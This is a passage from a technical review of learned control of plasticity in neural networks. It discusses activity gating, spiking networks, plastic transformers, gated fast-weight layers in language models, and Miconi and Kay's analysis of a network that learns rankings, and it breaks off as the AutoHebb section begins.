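On the first task, z was initially only weakly related to the hidden offset, which the agent could not yet know. As rewards came in, z settled at a nearly constant value that depended on the offset. Similar offsets produced similar values. Some units had positive slopes for some offsets and negative slopes for others, and some switched off over part of the range.

On the second task, z encoded the direction of the wind but not the position of the target. The agent could already see where the target was relative to itself, so it did not need to store the position. After about 40 steps the agent was moving well, though z was still changing as further gusts refined its estimate of the wind.

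The signal was harder to interpret on the third task. Some of its numbers tracked which target was good. Others kept changing and seemed to reflect the agent's current state. To find out how much these mattered, Vecoven and colleagues froze and unfroze z within a single episode:

1. With z frozen at its starting value, the agent followed its initial exploration strategy.
2. With z free to change, the agent learned which target was good and headed for it.
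3. With z frozen again, the agent still headed for the good target but was slightly worse at avoiding the bad one.
4. The researchers swapped the two rewards while z was still frozen, and the agent now went to the wrong target.
5. With z free once more, the agent adapted and went to the right one.

Freezing z was bound to stop the main network from adapting, because that network has fixed weights and receives only current inputs, so past rewards can affect it only through z. The third step is more informative. A constant z was enough to keep the agent going to the good target, so the signal worked mostly as a setting rather than as instructions for each move. The slight loss of skill suggests that the signal also carried some information about the agent's current situation. Vecoven and colleagues showed the agent's paths but gave no average scores, so the size of that loss is unknown.

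### What activity gating shares with the brain

*The Role of Neuromodulators in Cortical Plasticity. A Computational Perspective* (Pedrosa and Clopath, 2017) describes two main ways in which neuromodulators affect plasticity, by changing the learning rule and by raising neurons' activity. These can have different effects, even though Hebbian learning multiplies the learning rate by activity. In the paper's simulation, ten input neurons drove one output neuron, which initially preferred one of the inputs. When the inputs fired slowly, strong connections grew proportionally faster than weak ones, and the output neuron became more selective. A higher learning rate only increased this effect. But when the inputs fired ten times as fast, weak connections could grow proportionally faster, and the neuron became less selective.

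A change in a cell's responsiveness can also change its plasticity. In the simulated cortical cells of *The role of gain neuromodulation in layer-5 pyramidal neurons* (2025), stronger input to the outer branches made bursts of firing more likely, and the bursts sped up changes at the synapses. ANML is similar because its gate alters the response, which in turn alters the learning. In a network that gates only plasticity, the signal does not affect the current response.

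The Liège signal also persists. Once z has settled, it influences every action until new evidence changes it, much as a lasting chemical state alters how a circuit responds. ANML's gating network, by contrast, receives only the image, so the same image produces the same gates whether the last answer was right or wrong.

### What the designs lose without Hebbian weights

In *Backpropamine*, the plastic weights can keep an association after the signal falls to zero. The Liège network has no plastic weights, so everything it learns in an episode has to remain in the activity of the modulatory network and reach the main network through z. That was enough to store an offset, a wind direction or the identity of the better target, but the tasks didn't require the network to memorise many new items.

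ANML stores lasting memories, but unlike modulated Hebbian connections, it needs the correct answer for every image and an error calculated from that answer. Beaulieu and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate for each sequence length, so the base rate was still set from outside the network.

ANML's gate also cannot reverse learning, whereas a negative signal in the three-factor rule can. After a learning step, a feature's contribution to the output for the same image changes by −β × δ × (m × a)². Because the gate value m is squared, even a negative gate would move the output in the direction that reduces the error.

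The two kinds of modulation are compatible. Beaulieu and colleagues suggested combining ANML with modulated Hebbian plasticity, and *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) describes a layer whose signal can gate either plasticity or activity, as the designer chooses. Activity gating can also help a network use Hebbian memories it already has. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes a memory with Hebbian connections and a gate driven by the network's own activity. The gate let the network retrieve patterns that it had stored but could not recover without the gate.

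## Learned plasticity control in spiking networks and transformers

*Backpropamine* trained its modulatory signal in recurrent networks whose units output a continuous value at every step. Researchers have since applied the idea to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and to transformers. Some of the largest language models of 2026 also contain layers with a very similar equation, although their designers mainly wanted a kind of memory that used fewer computing resources.

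### Training through spikes

A neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs in a quantity called the membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse, and the potential resets. In the networks in *SpikePropamine* (Schmidgall, Ashkanazy and colleagues, 2021), the threshold is 10, and the effect of each incoming spike fades with a time constant of 10 steps.

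Spikes are a problem for gradient descent because the derivative of a neuron's output is either zero or undefined. If the potential rises from 9.2 to 9.3, still below the threshold, the output stays at 0. At the threshold, the output jumps. Calculated exactly, small changes to the network's constants would therefore appear to make almost no difference. Schmidgall and colleagues used an existing method, SLAYER, which runs the network with real spikes but substitutes a smooth curve for the derivative when it works backwards from the error. This surrogate gradient is largest near the threshold, so a neuron that almost fired receives more of the correction than one far from firing. SLAYER also passes the error back to earlier time steps, because a spike keeps affecting the next neuron for a while.

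Schmidgall and colleagues wrote their modulated rule in a general form:

new plastic weight = G(old plastic weight, sending activity, receiving activity, local quantities, M)

G can be any function with usable derivatives. The local quantities might include a learning rate or a neuron's average firing rate. M can come from any part of the network, from a separate network or from a formula that the designer supplies. One of the two versions they tested adapts Oja's rule:

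new plastic weight = (1 − η) × plastic weight + η × (m × receiving rate − plastic input) × sending rate

Each rate is the average number of spikes over a short interval, and the plastic input is the part of the receiving neuron's input that comes through its plastic weights. For example, if a neuron has one input with a plastic weight of 0.2, a sending rate of 0.5, a receiving rate of 0.4 and η = 0.1, the plastic input is 0.1. The weight rises to 0.215 if m is 2 and falls to 0.175 if m is 0. Each receiving neuron has its own m, a weighted sum of the firing rates in its layer, so this signal is much less of a broadcast than the single M(t) in *Backpropamine*.

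The main task was a simulated T-maze. Seven cues appeared on the left or right, each for 25 time steps, and after a delay the network had to turn towards the side where more cues had appeared. The network had 40 input neurons, 64 hidden neurons, two outputs and no recurrent connections. Networks with fixed weights failed, while all the plastic networks learned the task, the modulated ones about 50 training iterations sooner. Raising the level of random spiking made little difference.

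Schmidgall and colleagues compare this with the hidden-target task in *Backpropamine*, where only modulated networks succeeded. But in Schmidgall and colleagues' task, the same input neurons always stand for "left", so the network doesn't have to learn a new association in each episode. It only has to keep count, and it can use the plastic weights as a tally. The fixed-weight network could retain almost nothing of the early cues because it had no recurrent connections and its spikes faded within tens of steps. Its failure shows that the task needs some form of memory, but recurrent spiking networks had already solved it without plastic weights.

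Networks using the Oja-style rule fired almost twice as often without the modulatory signal as with it, which matters on low-power chips, where each spike uses energy. Reward cannot explain the signal's behavior during an episode, because the only reward came after the final turn.

In the other experiment, the networks controlled Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six powered joints. Schmidgall and colleagues trained them without disturbances, then tested them with altered joint friction, noisy movements or noisy sensory readings. The plastic networks lost little speed in the first two tests but were no better than fixed-weight networks in the third. Modulated and unmodulated networks trained about equally well. Running does not require learning within an episode, so this task was a poor test of control over learning.

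Schmidgall and Hays (2023) later used the same approach to train three-factor rules from neuroscience in *Meta-SpikePropamine*. *Multi-plasticity synergy with adaptive mechanism assignment for training spiking neural networks* uses trained coefficients to balance several learning mechanisms in spiking networks on brain-recording, image and speech data.

### One factor for erasing and writing

In the spiking rule, m affects only the new content, while a constant η sets how fast old content fades. Duan and colleagues tied the two together in recurrent networks:

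new plastic weight = (1 − η(t)) × plastic weight + η(t) × α × sending activity × receiving activity

The network computes η(t) at every step and applies the same value to all its plastic layers. Each connection again has its own coefficient α. Suppose a plastic weight is 0.5, α is 1 and the product of the activities is 0.4. If η(t) is 0.1, the old weight decays to 0.45 and the update adds 0.04, so the new weight is 0.49.

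This network cannot learn quickly without also forgetting quickly. At the maximum η(t) of 0.2, every plastic weight loses a fifth of its value at each step, and after ten steps only 11 per cent of an old memory is left. When η(t) is zero, the plastic weights do not change, so the network keeps its old memories but learns nothing new. Because η(t) is never negative, η(t) cannot reverse an association as M(t) can. Only a negative α can do that, and its effect lasts for the whole episode.

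The full formula for η(t) includes a safety limit:

η(t) = 0.2 × s(t) × min(1, 1/N)

Here s(t) is one of the network's outputs, squashed to between 0 and 1. N is the norm, or overall size, of the proposed change. It is calculated by squaring the product of activities at each plastic connection, adding the squares and taking the square root. If N is 1 or less, the limit has no effect. If N is 10, the limit cuts η(t) to a tenth, so the weight in the example would move only from 0.5 to 0.499. When Duan and colleagues raised the permitted norm from 1 to 100, training broke down in three of four runs on one memory task. Because of the limit, a burst of strong activity lowers η(t) whatever s(t) is, so the network's output only partly controls η(t).

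Duan and colleagues also introduced a gradient-based rule. At each step, the network computes a loss from its own outputs, without using a correct answer. The loss is the average square of a weighted combination of those outputs. The network then changes its plastic weights according to the gradient of this loss, scaled by η(t) and α. Meta-training shapes the network so that these changes are useful. Unlike a Hebbian change, the gradient carries information from the outputs back to earlier layers, so the layers can change in a coordinated way.

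They compared the rules on two kinds of task. In the image task, the network saw one labelled picture from each of five classes and had to classify new pictures, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. In the regression task, it had to work out a linear function from 10 or 20 examples.

| Recurrent network | Image accuracy | Regression error, 10 examples | Regression error, 20 examples |
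|---|---|---|---|
| No plasticity | 39.9% | 0.605 | 0.469 |
| Hebbian | 55.5% | 0.378 | 0.200 |
| Gradient-based | 51.2% | 0.301 | 0.108 |

The Hebbian rule did better when the network had to link a picture with a label, while the gradient-based rule did better when it had to infer what produced the examples, not just store them. The benefit also depended on the underlying network. An LSTM scored about 50 per cent on the image task with either rule or with neither.

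The most useful test of the signal η(t) was replacing it with a constant. Both rules then did worse on the copying task and on other tasks. The network therefore benefited from changing its plasticity during the episode, as well as from having plastic weights.

### A transformer with plastic layers

A transformer alternates between attention layers, where each position in a sequence draws on information from earlier positions, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (Chaudhary, 2025) made the feedforward layers plastic, using both of Duan and colleagues' rules and the same norm limit. It used the same transformer without plasticity for comparison and trained each version three times.

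The tasks also followed those of Duan and colleagues. In the copying task, the network had to reproduce five symbols after a 20-step delay. In cue–reward association, it had to recall the numbers paired with a few random cues. The two image tasks again had five classes, with one labelled example of each.

| Task and measure | Hebbian | Gradient-based | No plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, symbols recalled | 72.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
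| Copying, loss | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.415 |
| Cue–reward, loss on recall | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-FS photographs, accuracy | 31.9% | 27.4% | 28.9% |
| Omniglot characters, accuracy | 23.7% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Regression, error | 1.546 | 1.589 | 1.997 |

The gradient-based rule clearly beat the Hebbian rule only on copying recall. Chaudhary writes that it also had the lowest copying loss, but in his figures the Hebbian rule's loss is the lowest, by less than the variation between runs. On regression, the difference was too small to tell which rule was better, whereas the gradient-based rule was clearly better in Duan and colleagues' recurrent networks. Either kind of plasticity slightly worsened performance on cue–reward association.

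These transformers had learned very little. Each copying run trained on 100 sequences and each image run on a few hundred episodes, and the Omniglot scores are close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Duan and colleagues' Hebbian network scored 55.5 per cent on the same photographs. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a fully trained plastic transformer would compare with an ordinary one, which can already use earlier examples through attention.

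The plastic weights were also tiny. Chaudhary reports norms of about 0.007 for the Hebbian rule and 0.00002 for the gradient-based one. A fixed weight matrix of the same dimensions would start with a norm between 5 and 10 under the usual random initialisation. It is hard to see how such small plastic weights could affect recall. Some of the differences may come from side effects on training or, with three runs per version, from chance.

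Chaudhary found that η(t) averaged 0.084 on copying with the gradient-based rule and 0.0004 with the Hebbian rule. He interprets this as steady learning with the first rule and short bursts around important events with the second. The norm limit may explain much of the gap. In a layer with 128 sending and 256 receiving units whose activities are all about 1 in size, the Hebbian products have a norm of 181. The limit would then keep η(t) below 0.0012 even if the network set it to the maximum. His plots show averages for each pass through the training data, so they don't show when plasticity rose or fell within an episode.

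Chaudhary also tried to isolate the effect of the modulation by setting the maximum η(t) to zero. Accuracy on the photographs fell to 29.6 per cent, about the same as without plasticity. But that setting switches off all plastic change, so the test cannot show whether a varying η(t) is better than a constant one. In a deeper, eight-layer model, the gradient-based version became unstable after about 3,000 steps. The Hebbian version stayed stable but recalled no more than before.

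### Fast weights in language models

Attention becomes expensive in long texts because its cost grows with the square of the length. A cheaper kind of layer keeps a matrix of fixed size, S, and updates it with every token, which is a word or part of a word. From each token, the layer computes a key k, which works as a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. Both are lists of numbers. In the simplest version, the layer multiplies every number in v by every number in k and adds the results to the matrix:

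new S = S + v kᵀ

This is Hebbian plasticity, with the key as the sending activity, the value as the receiving activity and S as the plastic weights. Researchers call such a matrix fast weights. The layer reads from S by multiplying it by another list, the query. If the query resembles an old key, the result is roughly the value stored with that key.

The number of separate pairs that S can hold is limited, and after that they blur together. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, addressed this with a layer called Gated DeltaNet. *SWGDN* (2026), a paper on a later variant, writes its update in two steps:

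faded S = α × S

new S = faded S + β × (v − faded S k) kᵀ

The layer computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from each token. (This α is a fading factor, unrelated to the plasticity coefficient above.) The term in brackets is an error, the value to be stored minus the value the memory already returns for that key. β determines how much of the error to correct.

Suppose the memory does not decay, the key has length 1, the memory currently returns 0.5 for that key, and the new value is 1. With β at 0.4, the memory returns 0.7 after one write and 0.82 after a second write of the same pair, and further repetitions bring it closer to 1. With Hebbian writing at the same strength, the output would be 0.9, then 1.3, and would keep growing.

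For the current key, the update simplifies to:

value returned afterwards = (1 − β) × value returned before + β × new value

"Before" here means after fading. This update has the same form as Duan and colleagues' rule, with one computed factor that both erases and writes. But their η(t) shrinks every plastic weight, while β replaces only what the memory holds under the current key and leaves the content under unrelated keys unchanged. A separate factor, α, fades the whole memory. The Oja-style spiking rule is even closer to this update, since it also subtracts what the plastic weights already produce before it writes.

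Yang and colleagues describe β as an adaptive learning rate. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error for a single key and value, and the layer computes it without backpropagation. A language model with such layers therefore sets its own learning rate for each token.

This control differs from *Backpropamine*'s in several ways. Each layer has multiple heads, each with its own matrix and β, so no single value governs the network. A variant called Kimi Delta Attention lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, but *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that it still uses a single β for each write. β is also normally positive, so it can slow learning but not reverse it. The layer receives no reward and computes the value to store from the text itself, so β cannot respond to whether an answer turned out well unless the text contains that information.

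Within a layer, the memory S also does not influence its own learning rate, because α and β depend on the layer's current input and not on the contents of S. This lets the hardware process many tokens in parallel during training. A higher layer's input contains information from earlier text, so β can still reflect context. In *Backpropamine*, by contrast, the plastic weights shape the activity that produces the next modulatory signal.

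Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of essays. Gated DeltaNet, which both fades its memory and corrects errors, succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time. Mamba2, which fades its memory but doesn't correct errors, succeeded 56.2 per cent of the time, and DeltaNet, which corrects errors but never fades, 18.6 per cent. When the surrounding text was 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet did best, at 98.8 per cent, against 91.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 30.4 for Mamba2. Fading helps a model clear irrelevant text from its memory, but it reduces accuracy when there is little to clear.

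These tests compare update rules, so they do not show how much the model gains by computing β itself. The closest evidence is about fading. RetNet, whose fading rate does not depend on the text, had a perplexity of 19.08 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.56 for Mamba2, but the two designs differ in other ways too.

Gated DeltaNet still did worse than an ordinary transformer at retrieving facts from real documents, averaging 30.6 per cent against 37.0. A mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers scored 39.0, and developers have mostly adopted such mixtures. According to Raschka's *hybrid attention*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, or 45 of the 60 layers in a version with 397 billion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot built its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026). K3 has 69 such layers and 24 with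 full attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

Fast weights with a learned write strength are common in large open models but far from universal, and several open models of early 2026 used other designs. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* notes that Kimi K2.5 (K3's predecessor) and GLM-5 relied on a compressed form of attention, and Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes Arcee's Trinity, which limits most of its attention layers to a window of recent text. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use such fast weights.

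## A network that learns rankings and how its signal works

The *Backpropamine* experiments showed that a self-generated signal could help a network learn, but not how it did so. Miconi and Kay (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, worked this out for a network of nearly the same design. They trained it to learn rankings and cut each trial to four time steps so that they could follow the weight changes at each step. They found that the signal had two roles within a single trial, and that when the reward arrived, the signal did not depend on it.

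### Transitive inference and list linking

Suppose eight unfamiliar pictures have a hidden order, from A at the top to H at the bottom. A learner sees two pictures at a time, chooses one and finds out whether that one ranks higher. During training it sees only neighbours: A with B, B with C, and so on down to G with H. The test then includes pairs it has never seen together, such as B and F. Getting these right takes transitive inference, which here means concluding that B ranks above F because B ranks above C, C above D, D above E and E above F. Humans, monkeys, rodents, birds and insects can all do this.

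Counting how often each picture was the right answer is not enough to learn the ranking. B is right when it appears with C and wrong when it appears with A, and every other picture except A and H is also right with one neighbour and wrong with the other. If all the neighbouring pairs appear equally often, B and F will have the same record.

List linking is harder. The learner first learns two lists, A to D and E to H, without any information about how they relate. It then sees D with E and learns that D ranks higher. This puts the whole first list above the second, so the learner should now choose C over F. Monkeys and humans can make this inference soon after seeing the linking pair. A simple learning rule has trouble with it because the places of C and F in the overall order have to change, even though neither was present when D and E were shown.

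### The network and its trials

The network has 200 recurrent units, all linked to one another by plastic connections. Each item is a random string of 15 binary values, and every episode uses new strings. The network receives the two items, its previous response and the latest reward, which is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Its outputs give the probability of choosing the first item or the second.

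The modulatory signal m(t) is a weighted sum of the same 200 units' activities. *Backpropamine* used a squashing function to keep the signal between −1 and 1, but Miconi and Kay's equations have no such function. One version of the code, which Miconi published as *Meta-training plastic networks for transitive inference*, instead takes the difference between two squashed outputs and multiplies it by a trained constant. According to a comment in the code, this makes it easy for the network to hold the signal at zero, because the difference is zero when both outputs are at their maximum or both at their minimum.

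Within an episode, reward is only an input to the network. The plasticity rule has no term for it, so a reward of −1 changes the weights only if the network turns it into a suitable signal. Reward has a direct role only between episodes, when gradient descent adjusts the network's constants to increase total reward. Rewards in the last ten trials count four times as much as the others.

Plastic weights change by the retroactive rule from *Backpropamine*, in which m(t) multiplies an eligibility trace. Gradient descent could choose how fast the trace faded, and across many experiments it settled on a rate close to 1. At that rate, each new product of activities replaces almost the whole of the old trace. The rule then simplifies to:

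change in plastic weight at step t ≈ m(t) × receiving unit's total input at step t − 1 × sending activity at step t − 2

In this network, then, the trace is a delay of one step and not a slowly fading record. It cannot preserve an event until a later reward arrives, so the network has to bridge the gap some other way. The delay also determines what the signal can affect at each step of a trial:

| Step | Event | What m(t) can link |
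|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two items appear | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The network chooses | Nothing yet |
| 3 | The reward arrives | Activity at step 1 with activity at step 2 |
| 4 | Blank delay | Activity at step 2 with activity at step 3 |

Miconi and Kay cleared the units' activity and the eligibility traces at the start of every trial, so no learning could happen in the first two steps and only the plastic weights could carry information from one trial to the next. When they left the activity in place, the trained networks processed successive trials in parallel, which made them harder to analyse.

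An episode consists of 20 trials with neighbouring pairs, followed by 10 test trials with any pair. The number of items varied between four and nine during meta-training, and the analyses used eight. Eight items form seven neighbouring pairs, so each pair appears fewer than three times on average before the test.

### What the trained networks could do

Miconi and Kay ran meta-training 30 times, for 30,000 episodes each. In 28 runs, the final network performed well. The networks from the other two runs performed clearly worse and used a different method. The high-performing networks all appeared to share one method, so the researchers examined one representative network in detail.

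That network made the same kinds of errors as animals and people. It was more accurate when two items were further apart in the ranking (the symbolic distance effect), so it did worst on neighbouring pairs, the only ones it had practised in the first 20 trials. It also did better on pairs that included A or H than on other pairs the same distance apart, such as AC compared with CE (the end-anchor effect). This may be partly because A is always the right choice and H never is, so the feedback about them is consistent.

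Showing the same pair many times in a row did not disrupt the ranking either. Such repetition disrupts some learning models of transitive inference, but not living subjects.

To test list linking, Miconi and Kay gave the network ten trials with neighbouring pairs from A to D, ten with neighbouring pairs from E to H, and four with the linking pair, DE. They then tested it on one pair from the full list and repeated the procedure 2,000 times with new items. The network ranked items correctly across the two lists, although its meta-training had not included list linking. It was weakest on the pairs next to the link, especially CD, and monkeys have shown the same weakness in experiments.

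In a control condition, the network saw E and F once instead of the four trials with D and E. It did far worse than chance on pairs such as CE, choosing E because E is at the top of its list and C is near the bottom of its own. An earlier version of the paper, Miconi and Kay's *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2023), also reports that the unlinked network did very well on more distant pairs, as it would if it compared each item's position within its own list.

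Suppose a learner makes such a comparison, always choosing the item with the higher position in its own list and guessing when the positions are equal. It will be wrong on 14 per cent of pairs one place apart in the full order, 33 per cent of those two apart, 60 per cent three apart and 50 per cent four apart, and it will make no errors on more distant pairs. The unlinked network's errors also peaked at intermediate distances, as monkeys' errors do when they have learned two lists without a link.

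The two conditions differed in the number of extra trials (one versus four) and in the pair shown. This hardly weakens the comparison, because no number of trials with E and F could reveal which list ranks higher.

### Comparing items by subtraction

The trained network compares two items by subtracting one from the other. The input weights for the second item are almost the negative of those for the first (correlation about −0.9), so the activity at step 1 is roughly the first item's pattern minus the second's. The plastic connections then transform each item's pattern into a new one, and the activity at step 2 is roughly the difference between the new patterns.

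Miconi and Kay presented each item alone to see what the plastic connections had stored about it. They measured how closely the resulting pattern matched the output weights, which determine the choice. The match fell steadily from strongly positive for A to strongly negative for H. In effect, each item has a score, and the network chooses between two items by the difference in their scores.

Suppose the scores run from 7 for A through 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5 to −7 for H. For B against F, the difference is 5 − (−3), or 8, so the network chooses B. It can do this without having seen the pair before, because any two scores can be subtracted. For C against D, the difference is only 2. Small errors in the scores can easily reverse a difference of 2 but rarely one of 8, which explains the symbolic distance effect.

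By step 2, the network had already merged the two items' ranks into a difference, so the researchers could not reliably recover either rank from its activity. The opposed input weights emerged during meta-training. They are not essential, since networks with frozen random input weights performed about as well.

### Recalling items that are not present

Subtraction explains the network's choices but not where the scores come from. List linking requires changing the scores of items that are not on display, so the simplest learning rule could not account for it. Under that rule, the network would link the items at step 1 with its choice at step 2, then strengthen or reverse the link when the reward arrives at step 3. This would change only the scores of the two items on display.

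Miconi and Kay tracked the scores through each trial and found only small changes at step 3. Most of the learning happened at step 4, after the reward had gone. Learning at this step also changed the scores of items that had not appeared in that trial.

The items appear only at step 1, but the plasticity rule at step 4 can combine only the activities from steps 2 and 3. The rule can therefore change an item's score only if the network's activity at step 2 contains some information about the item. The researchers looked for the original patterns at that step and did not find them.

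Miconi and Kay then considered whether the network might represent the items in another form. Each connection has its own plasticity coefficient, so the pattern that produces the right weight changes need not resemble the pattern the item first evoked. For each item, they calculated which pattern would move its score in the right direction. These recoded patterns were present at step 2, although their correlations with the original patterns were below 0.1 in absolute value. They call this reinstatement because activity representing the items returns after the items have gone.

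This evidence is somewhat indirect because the researchers derived the patterns from their own account of how the learning worked. But the patterns appeared at the predicted step, with the predicted signs and for the expected items. In the preprint, Miconi and Kay also report that an item's score moved more at step 4 when its recoded pattern appeared more strongly at step 2. To check their account further, they wrote the procedure as a small program without neurons, and the program learned suitable scores within an episode.

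The network reinstates the two displayed items even on the first trial of an episode, before any plastic weight has changed, because meta-training built this ability into the fixed weights. But it has to learn within the episode to reinstate their neighbours. By trial 20, showing D and E also reinstated C and F, and more weakly B and G. If the network had never seen C with D, C's score did not change.

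Recall therefore contributes to learning but not to the choice, which the network makes after a single pass through the plastic connections. Brains also reactivate earlier experiences. The best-known example is hippocampal replay, which tends to occur spontaneously and often between periods of activity, whereas reinstatement in the network happens at a fixed point in every trial. Neuroscientists often look for reactivation by searching for the activity that the original stimulus produced. That method would have missed the reinstatement here because the network recodes what it recalls.

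### One trial with D and E

The clearest example comes from episodes in which D and E first appeared together on trial 20. Until then, the network had seen D only as the lowest item among A to D, and E only as the highest among E to H. It therefore chose E, and the preprint describes such errors as "confidently wrong". Suppose D is the first item of the pair:

1. D and E appear. The activity is roughly D's pattern minus E's.
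2. The network chooses E. Its activity also contains the recoded patterns of D and C with a positive sign, and those of E and F with a negative sign.
3. The reward of −1 arrives. The activity now contains a recoded version of the choice, with the sign for "second item". A negative m(t) links D with E, so that in later trials each will bring back the other.
4. A strongly negative m(t) acts on the link between the items at step 2 and the choice at step 3. With a positive signal, this link would lower D and C and raise E and F, which would make the error worse. The negative signal reverses the change, so D and C move up and E and F move down.

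Some made-up scores show why it matters that C and F move. Each list starts with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The third column shows a possible outcome when C and F move along with D and E, and the fourth shows what happens when only D and E move.

| Item | Before the linking trials | D, E and their neighbours move | Only D and E move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |
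| D | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| F | 1 | −1.2 | 1 |
| G | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| H | −3 | −3 | −3 |

In the third column, the scores fall steadily from A to H, so every pair is ranked correctly. In the fourth, D now scores higher than E, but F still scores higher than C. The correction has also disrupted rankings the network had already learned, moving D above C and E below F.

The third column may also explain why the network performs poorly on CD after linking. D starts at the bottom of its list and its score has to rise more than C's, so it can end up just below C. The two scores are then so close that a small error reverses their order.

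### The two parts of the signal

Linking neighbours and correcting scores require different signals, and m(t) supplies both, one step apart.

At step 3, when the reward arrives, m(t) has the same sign whether the choice was right or wrong. The sign doesn't need to depend on the choice because C and D are neighbours either way. It is negative to compensate for the subtraction, which gives the two items opposite signs. In a trial with C and D, ordinary Hebbian learning would link D's pattern with a reversed version of C's. When D later appeared with E, C's pattern would return with the wrong sign, and C's score would fall as D's rose. A negative signal makes the link positive, so the scores of C and D rise or fall together.

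The signal is negative after correct choices as well as incorrect ones, so a negative value does not mean that the outcome was bad. The sign is also arbitrary, as in *Backpropamine*. Miconi's code contains a disabled line that reverses the signs of m(t) and all the plasticity coefficients together, with a comment that this should leave the system unchanged. With that line enabled, the signal at step 3 would be consistently positive.

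The preprint also reports that the signal at step 3 is negative early in the episode and gradually rises. Miconi and Kay don't explain this rise, but it may be useful because the last ten trials include distant pairs such as A and G, and linking these as neighbours would mislead later learning.

It is also unclear how the network tracks its progress through the episode. One version of Miconi's code provides the elapsed fraction of the episode as an input, so the network in that version could base the drift on it. The published description of the inputs does not include it. Without that input, the network would have to get the information from its plastic weights, since nothing else survives from trial to trial. Either way, this part of the signal looks more like a preset schedule than the part that follows it.

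At step 4, m(t) depends strongly on the reward received one step earlier. It is strongly negative after an error and positive or close to zero after a correct choice, so the network makes large corrections after mistakes and often changes little after successes. Miconi and Kay show this by comparing correct and incorrect choices on the fifth trial of 2,000 episodes. They did not sort the errors by how confident the network had been, so the comparison cannot show whether a surprising mistake produces a larger signal than an expected one.

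Averaging m(t) over the whole trial would have hidden the difference between the two parts. The same problem may explain some of the puzzling signals in *Backpropamine*, since the peaks and troughs in those signals may also have had separate roles. However, those networks faced a different task, and nobody has traced their learning in the same way.

### A simpler solution that cannot link lists

The two weaker networks used the simple method that Miconi and Kay had ruled out for the others. Their signal depended strongly on reward at step 3, when the reward arrived. It linked the displayed items with the choice and strengthened or reversed that link according to the outcome. After the first several trials, these networks learned only from errors.

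Miconi and Kay call this the passive solution, and the one that reinstates earlier items the active solution. The passive networks could still infer the order of pairs they had never seen, though with more errors, and they showed the symbolic distance effect. But they failed at list linking because each trial updated only the items on display, as in the last column of the made-up scores. Transitive inference alone is therefore weak evidence that a network or an animal recalls earlier items while it learns.

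Meta-training rewarded only performance on single lists, so the active networks must have gained the ability to link lists as a by-product. Reinstatement probably helps with a single list because each trial adjusts four or more scores instead of two, which is useful when each neighbouring pair appears fewer than three times. In the preprint, Miconi and Kay report that nearly all networks settled on one of these two solutions, in proportions that varied across a range of settings.

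The passive network was the less capable learner, even though its signal looks more like the textbook account of dopamine, responding to reward as it arrives. In the active network, the signal has its most important effect one step later, at step 4. By then, recurrent activity has reinstated the right items, without which the signal would have nothing useful to act on.

Levine and colleagues later found a similar difference between versions of AutoHebb, their feedforward successor to this network. The simplest ranking version updates only the items on display. Linking lists required a second set of plastic weights, which store which items have appeared together.

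## AutoHebb: a separate network that controls learning

In the ranking network that Miconi and Kay analysed, the same 200 recurrent units represented the items, made the choice and produced the modulatory signal, so tracing what the signal did took a lot of work. Kay then worked with Daniel Levine and David van Dijk on a simpler design called AutoHebb (short for autonomous Hebbian network), published at the end of October 2026. It has no recurrent connections, and a separate network computes the signal.

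### Two networks and one trial

The main network produces the answers. Activity passes through a few hidden layers, usually of 200 units each, to the output, without looping back. Each plastic connection has the usual fixed and plastic parts.

The control network has a single hidden layer. It receives h, the activity of the main network's last hidden layer, and r, the feedback on the answer, which is 1 when the answer was right. From these it computes the modulatory signal m:

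control activity = tanh(V × h + v × r + bias)

m = tanh(u × control activity + bias)

The weights V, v and u stay constant during an episode. The feedback and the activity go through the squashing function together, so the effect of one can depend on the other. For example, suppose the control network has one unit, h is a single number, V is 2, v is −2, u is 1 and both biases are zero. After a right answer, m is 0 if h is 1, but −0.73 if h is 0.2.

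The signal then multiplies the change in every plastic weight:

new plastic weight = λ × plastic weight + η × m × sending activity × receiving activity

The decay factor λ is 1 in most of the experiments, so the plastic weights do not fade. A trial goes as follows:

1. Two items appear side by side. Each is a random string of 100 values, all either −1 or 1.
2. Activity passes once through the main network, and the output gives one of two answers.
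3. The environment returns feedback on whether the answer was right.
4. The control network combines this feedback with the last hidden layer's activity and produces m.
5. Every plastic weight changes by the three-factor rule, and the next trial begins.

Only the plastic weights carry over to the next trial. The network computes m again each time, and it uses no eligibility trace because the feedback arrives while the relevant activity is still present.

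An episode of the ranking task has 20 practice trials with neighbouring pairs and 10 test trials with a mixture of pairs. After each episode, gradient descent adjusts the constants of both networks to bring the outputs closer to the correct answers. During an episode, however, the network's only feedback is whether its answer was right. Training runs for up to 100,000 episodes.

Levine and colleagues also counted errors on unpractised pairs three times as heavily as other errors. When they ignored the practised pairs altogether, the networks ranked unpractised pairs almost perfectly but did worse at the grouping task. For the final measurements, they froze the plastic weights before the test trials so that the networks could not learn from feedback on the test pairs.

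### Grouping, and two tasks in a row

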